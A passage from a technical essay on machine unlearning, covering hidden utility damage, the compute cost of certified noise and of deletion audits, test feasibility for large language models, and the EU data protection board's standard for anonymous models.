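The last two columns show that common utility tests can miss severe damage. A test on general text would have shown no damage in the first five models, and multiple-choice questions on related subjects would have shown only mild damage in DPO, at 6.6%. But DPO's perplexity on related text had risen by a factor of about 10²⁸, so the model could hardly predict biology text even though it could still answer multiple-choice biology questions. Utility tests therefore need to cover related subjects and include free text.

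Some damage from unlearning appears only when somebody trains the model further. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) used eight unlearning methods to remove the influence of 20% of the training images from a CIFAR-100 classifier. They then replaced each model's last layer and trained only that layer to recognise flower species. The original model reached 89.7% accuracy, and a model retrained without the removed images reached 90.3%. Seven of the eight unlearned models reached between 75.5% and 85.6%. The eighth matched the original, but its internal features were also nearly the same as the original's, so the unlearning method may have changed the model very little. A company that tested the classifier only on its current task could miss this loss.

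### What certified noise costs

The noise that certified unlearning adds to hide the deleted data also obscures what the model learned from the rest of the data. Koloskova and colleagues measured the effect on computing time by counting how many passes through the data each approach needed to reach a given accuracy, with the certificate fixed at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Target accuracy | Retraining | Certified unlearning | Saving |
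|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 weights | 30% | 6 passes | 4 passes | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 weights | 40% | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 weights | 50% | 30 | 23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on public images | 85% | about 10 | 9 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained on public images | 60% | 34 | 32 | 6% |

The saving was largest for models of little practical use. Training with differential privacy from the start did even worse, never exceeding 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 within 50 passes. This was true even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50, because the noise had to cover the whole forget set at once.

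*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* explains why the saving may have to be small. The certificate holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If "failure" means missing a target accuracy after T steps, then

Pr(failure from random weights) ≤ e^ε · Pr(failure from the original model) + 2δ

Suppose T steps of noisy fine-tuning from the original model miss the target only 1% of the time. At ε = 1, the same procedure started from random weights would miss it at most about 2.7% of the time. It would therefore train a model from scratch in T steps, so T can't be much smaller than the number of steps the fastest retraining takes.

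By this argument, if the certificate holds, random starting weights should give nearly the same savings as those in the table above. The savings would then come from something else in the procedure, such as a starting point that happens to train quickly, and not from knowledge preserved from the original model. Running the procedure from random weights would test this.

Standard noisy fine-tuning reduced a small image model's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps didn't restore its accuracy. To avoid this loss, the paper's version gives up the guarantee for arbitrary starting weights. It sets the noise according to the measured distance between the original and retrained models, and adds noise to only one block of weights at a time. In a test that deleted one CIFAR-10 class, this version reached 83.4% accuracy in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46.4 minutes.

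But the certificate now depends on the measured distance being right, and the researchers estimated that distance from ten pairs of training runs. If each run takes as long as retraining, the estimate takes about 15 hours, and it takes 21 deletions to save that much time. A different kind of deletion needs a new estimate.

### The time a deletion takes

Methods without certificates save much more time, at least on image classifiers. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) report in *Learning with Unlearning* that retraining on CIFAR-100 took 701 seconds, their own method took 60 and the fastest alternative took 7.8, though they call these timings indicative only. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) reports 41 minutes for unlearning and 422 for retraining on 310,000 images of food, but notes that the argument for computing savings on larger models is an extrapolation. The ratio is probably far more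 favourable for language models, because pretraining takes so much computing, but hardly anyone can afford to measure it. Finding good settings adds to the computing a company needs, because each setting it tries requires another run.

A fast unlearning method is of little use if it never reaches the model that retraining would produce. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which gradient ascent needs nearly as much optimisation as retraining. The data contain an easy shortcut and a harder pattern, in which the label depends on whether two signs agree. A small forget set reverses the harder pattern, and its examples are scaled to cancel out that pattern in the remaining data. The original model therefore learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the harder pattern becomes useful, and the retrained model relies on it almost entirely.

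Unlearning then has to teach the model something it has not learned before. If training takes time T, gradient ascent needs at least (1 − ζ)T to reach the retrained model's balance between the two features, and ζ can be arbitrarily small if the shortcut is strong enough or the starting weights are small enough. Training on random labels for the forget set never reaches that balance, even with fine-tuning on the retain set. With a 1% forget set, it leaves the shortcut 49.5 times as strong as the harder pattern, while in the retrained model that ratio goes to zero.

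The theorem covers a tiny model with data constructed to show the effect, and it counts optimisation time rather than computing. Gradient ascent processes only the forget set, so if that set is 1% of the data, each step takes about a hundredth of the computing of a retraining step, and the method could still use much less computing overall. The result matters mostly for distinguishability, because someone who only wants Adler's code to be unrecoverable doesn't need the model to learn what it would have learned without the email.

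### The time a test takes

Sampling tests need no training, and generating and scoring the 80,000 answers in the leak@k test on TOFU took less than an hour. The number of answers grows quickly as a test covers more questions or sampling settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues also tried 16 more combinations of sampling settings on 100 news questions, which required another 320,000 answers for a single unlearned model.

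Distinguishability tests are much more expensive because they need many models. To audit certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues considered 20 possible forget sets, with 50 calibration runs for each and 100 test runs:

20 · 50 + 100 = 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning

Retraining took Vahedifar and colleagues 701 seconds. At that rate, 1,100 training runs would take almost nine days on one processor. The audit of methods without guarantees needed 60 runs, 50 for calibration and 10 for testing, which would take about 12 hours.

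Suppose unlearning takes a tenth as much compute as retraining. Each deletion then saves 0.9 retraining runs, while each round of the audit uses the compute of 1.1 runs. The 60-round audit uses up the savings from 74 deletions, and the 1,100-round audit uses up the savings from 1,345. Unlearning with an audit therefore saves compute overall only for a company with a steady stream of similar requests.

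Training fewer models saves computing, but the test may then miss leaks. Vahedifar and colleagues ran a per-example membership test with only 16 shadow models. In one experiment, their unlearned model still classified 95.6% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 69.5% for the retrained one. The membership test gave an AUC of 0.551, close to chance. An adversary who only checks whether the model classifies the image correctly would have an AUC of (0.956 + 1 − 0.695)/2, or 0.63, so on these figures the membership test missed a difference that accuracy reveals.

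For large language models, the number of training runs decides which tests are feasible.

| Test | Work needed | Feasible for a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a known answer | One pass per question | Yes |
| Sampling | Tens of thousands of generations | Yes |
| Rounding the weights | One conversion, then the tests above | Yes |
| Fine-tuning attack | Often a few hundred steps per attack | Yes, with access to the weights or a fine-tuning service |
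| Comparison with a retrained model | One training run | Only for facts learned in fine-tuning |
| Membership test with shadow models | 16 to several hundred training runs | Only on small models or short fine-tuning runs |
| Audit of ε | 60 to 1,100 training runs | Only on small models or short fine-tuning runs |

Even tests without retraining can require more computing than researchers can spare. Ataee and Triantafillou had to cut the samples for one of their measurements from 200 to 50 on a model with 32 billion weights, and they did not run it on two of the benchmarks. The evidence about pretrained knowledge in large models therefore comes almost entirely from recovery experiments, most of which lack the retrained model that would show how much of the recovery is guessing.

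### Who sets the pass mark

How to trade utility against deletion depends partly on who asked for the deletion. A developer that decides to suppress hazardous knowledge can weigh the remaining risk against the model's usefulness. McKinney and colleagues design their method for this case. They exclude cases where people withdraw their own data, because a company can't then protect utility at the expense of the deletion. On that view, the bank isn't free to choose λ when it handles Adler's request.

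European regulators have come closest to a legal standard. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024, which addresses when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and therefore falls outside data protection rules. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. In July 2025 France's data protection authority published guidance on how developers can carry out and document this analysis, including by attacking their own models.

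The opinion doesn't say what a company must achieve after an erasure request, and it gives no number for "insignificant". But its wording fits some metrics better than others. It concerns what an attacker can obtain, which is closer to plain recovery success than to excess recovery. "Means reasonably likely to be used" amounts to a budget. And since the standard is a threshold, the developer's problem changes from minimising a weighted sum to

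minimise Damage(M*, M), subject to AttackSuccess@B(M*) ≤ τ

where τ is whatever the regulator accepts as insignificant. A useful model gets no allowance for leaking more.

The opinion also requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough. For example, RULE's leakage of 0.041 on TOFU could mean that about 16 of the 400 facts appear nearly every time and the others never do.
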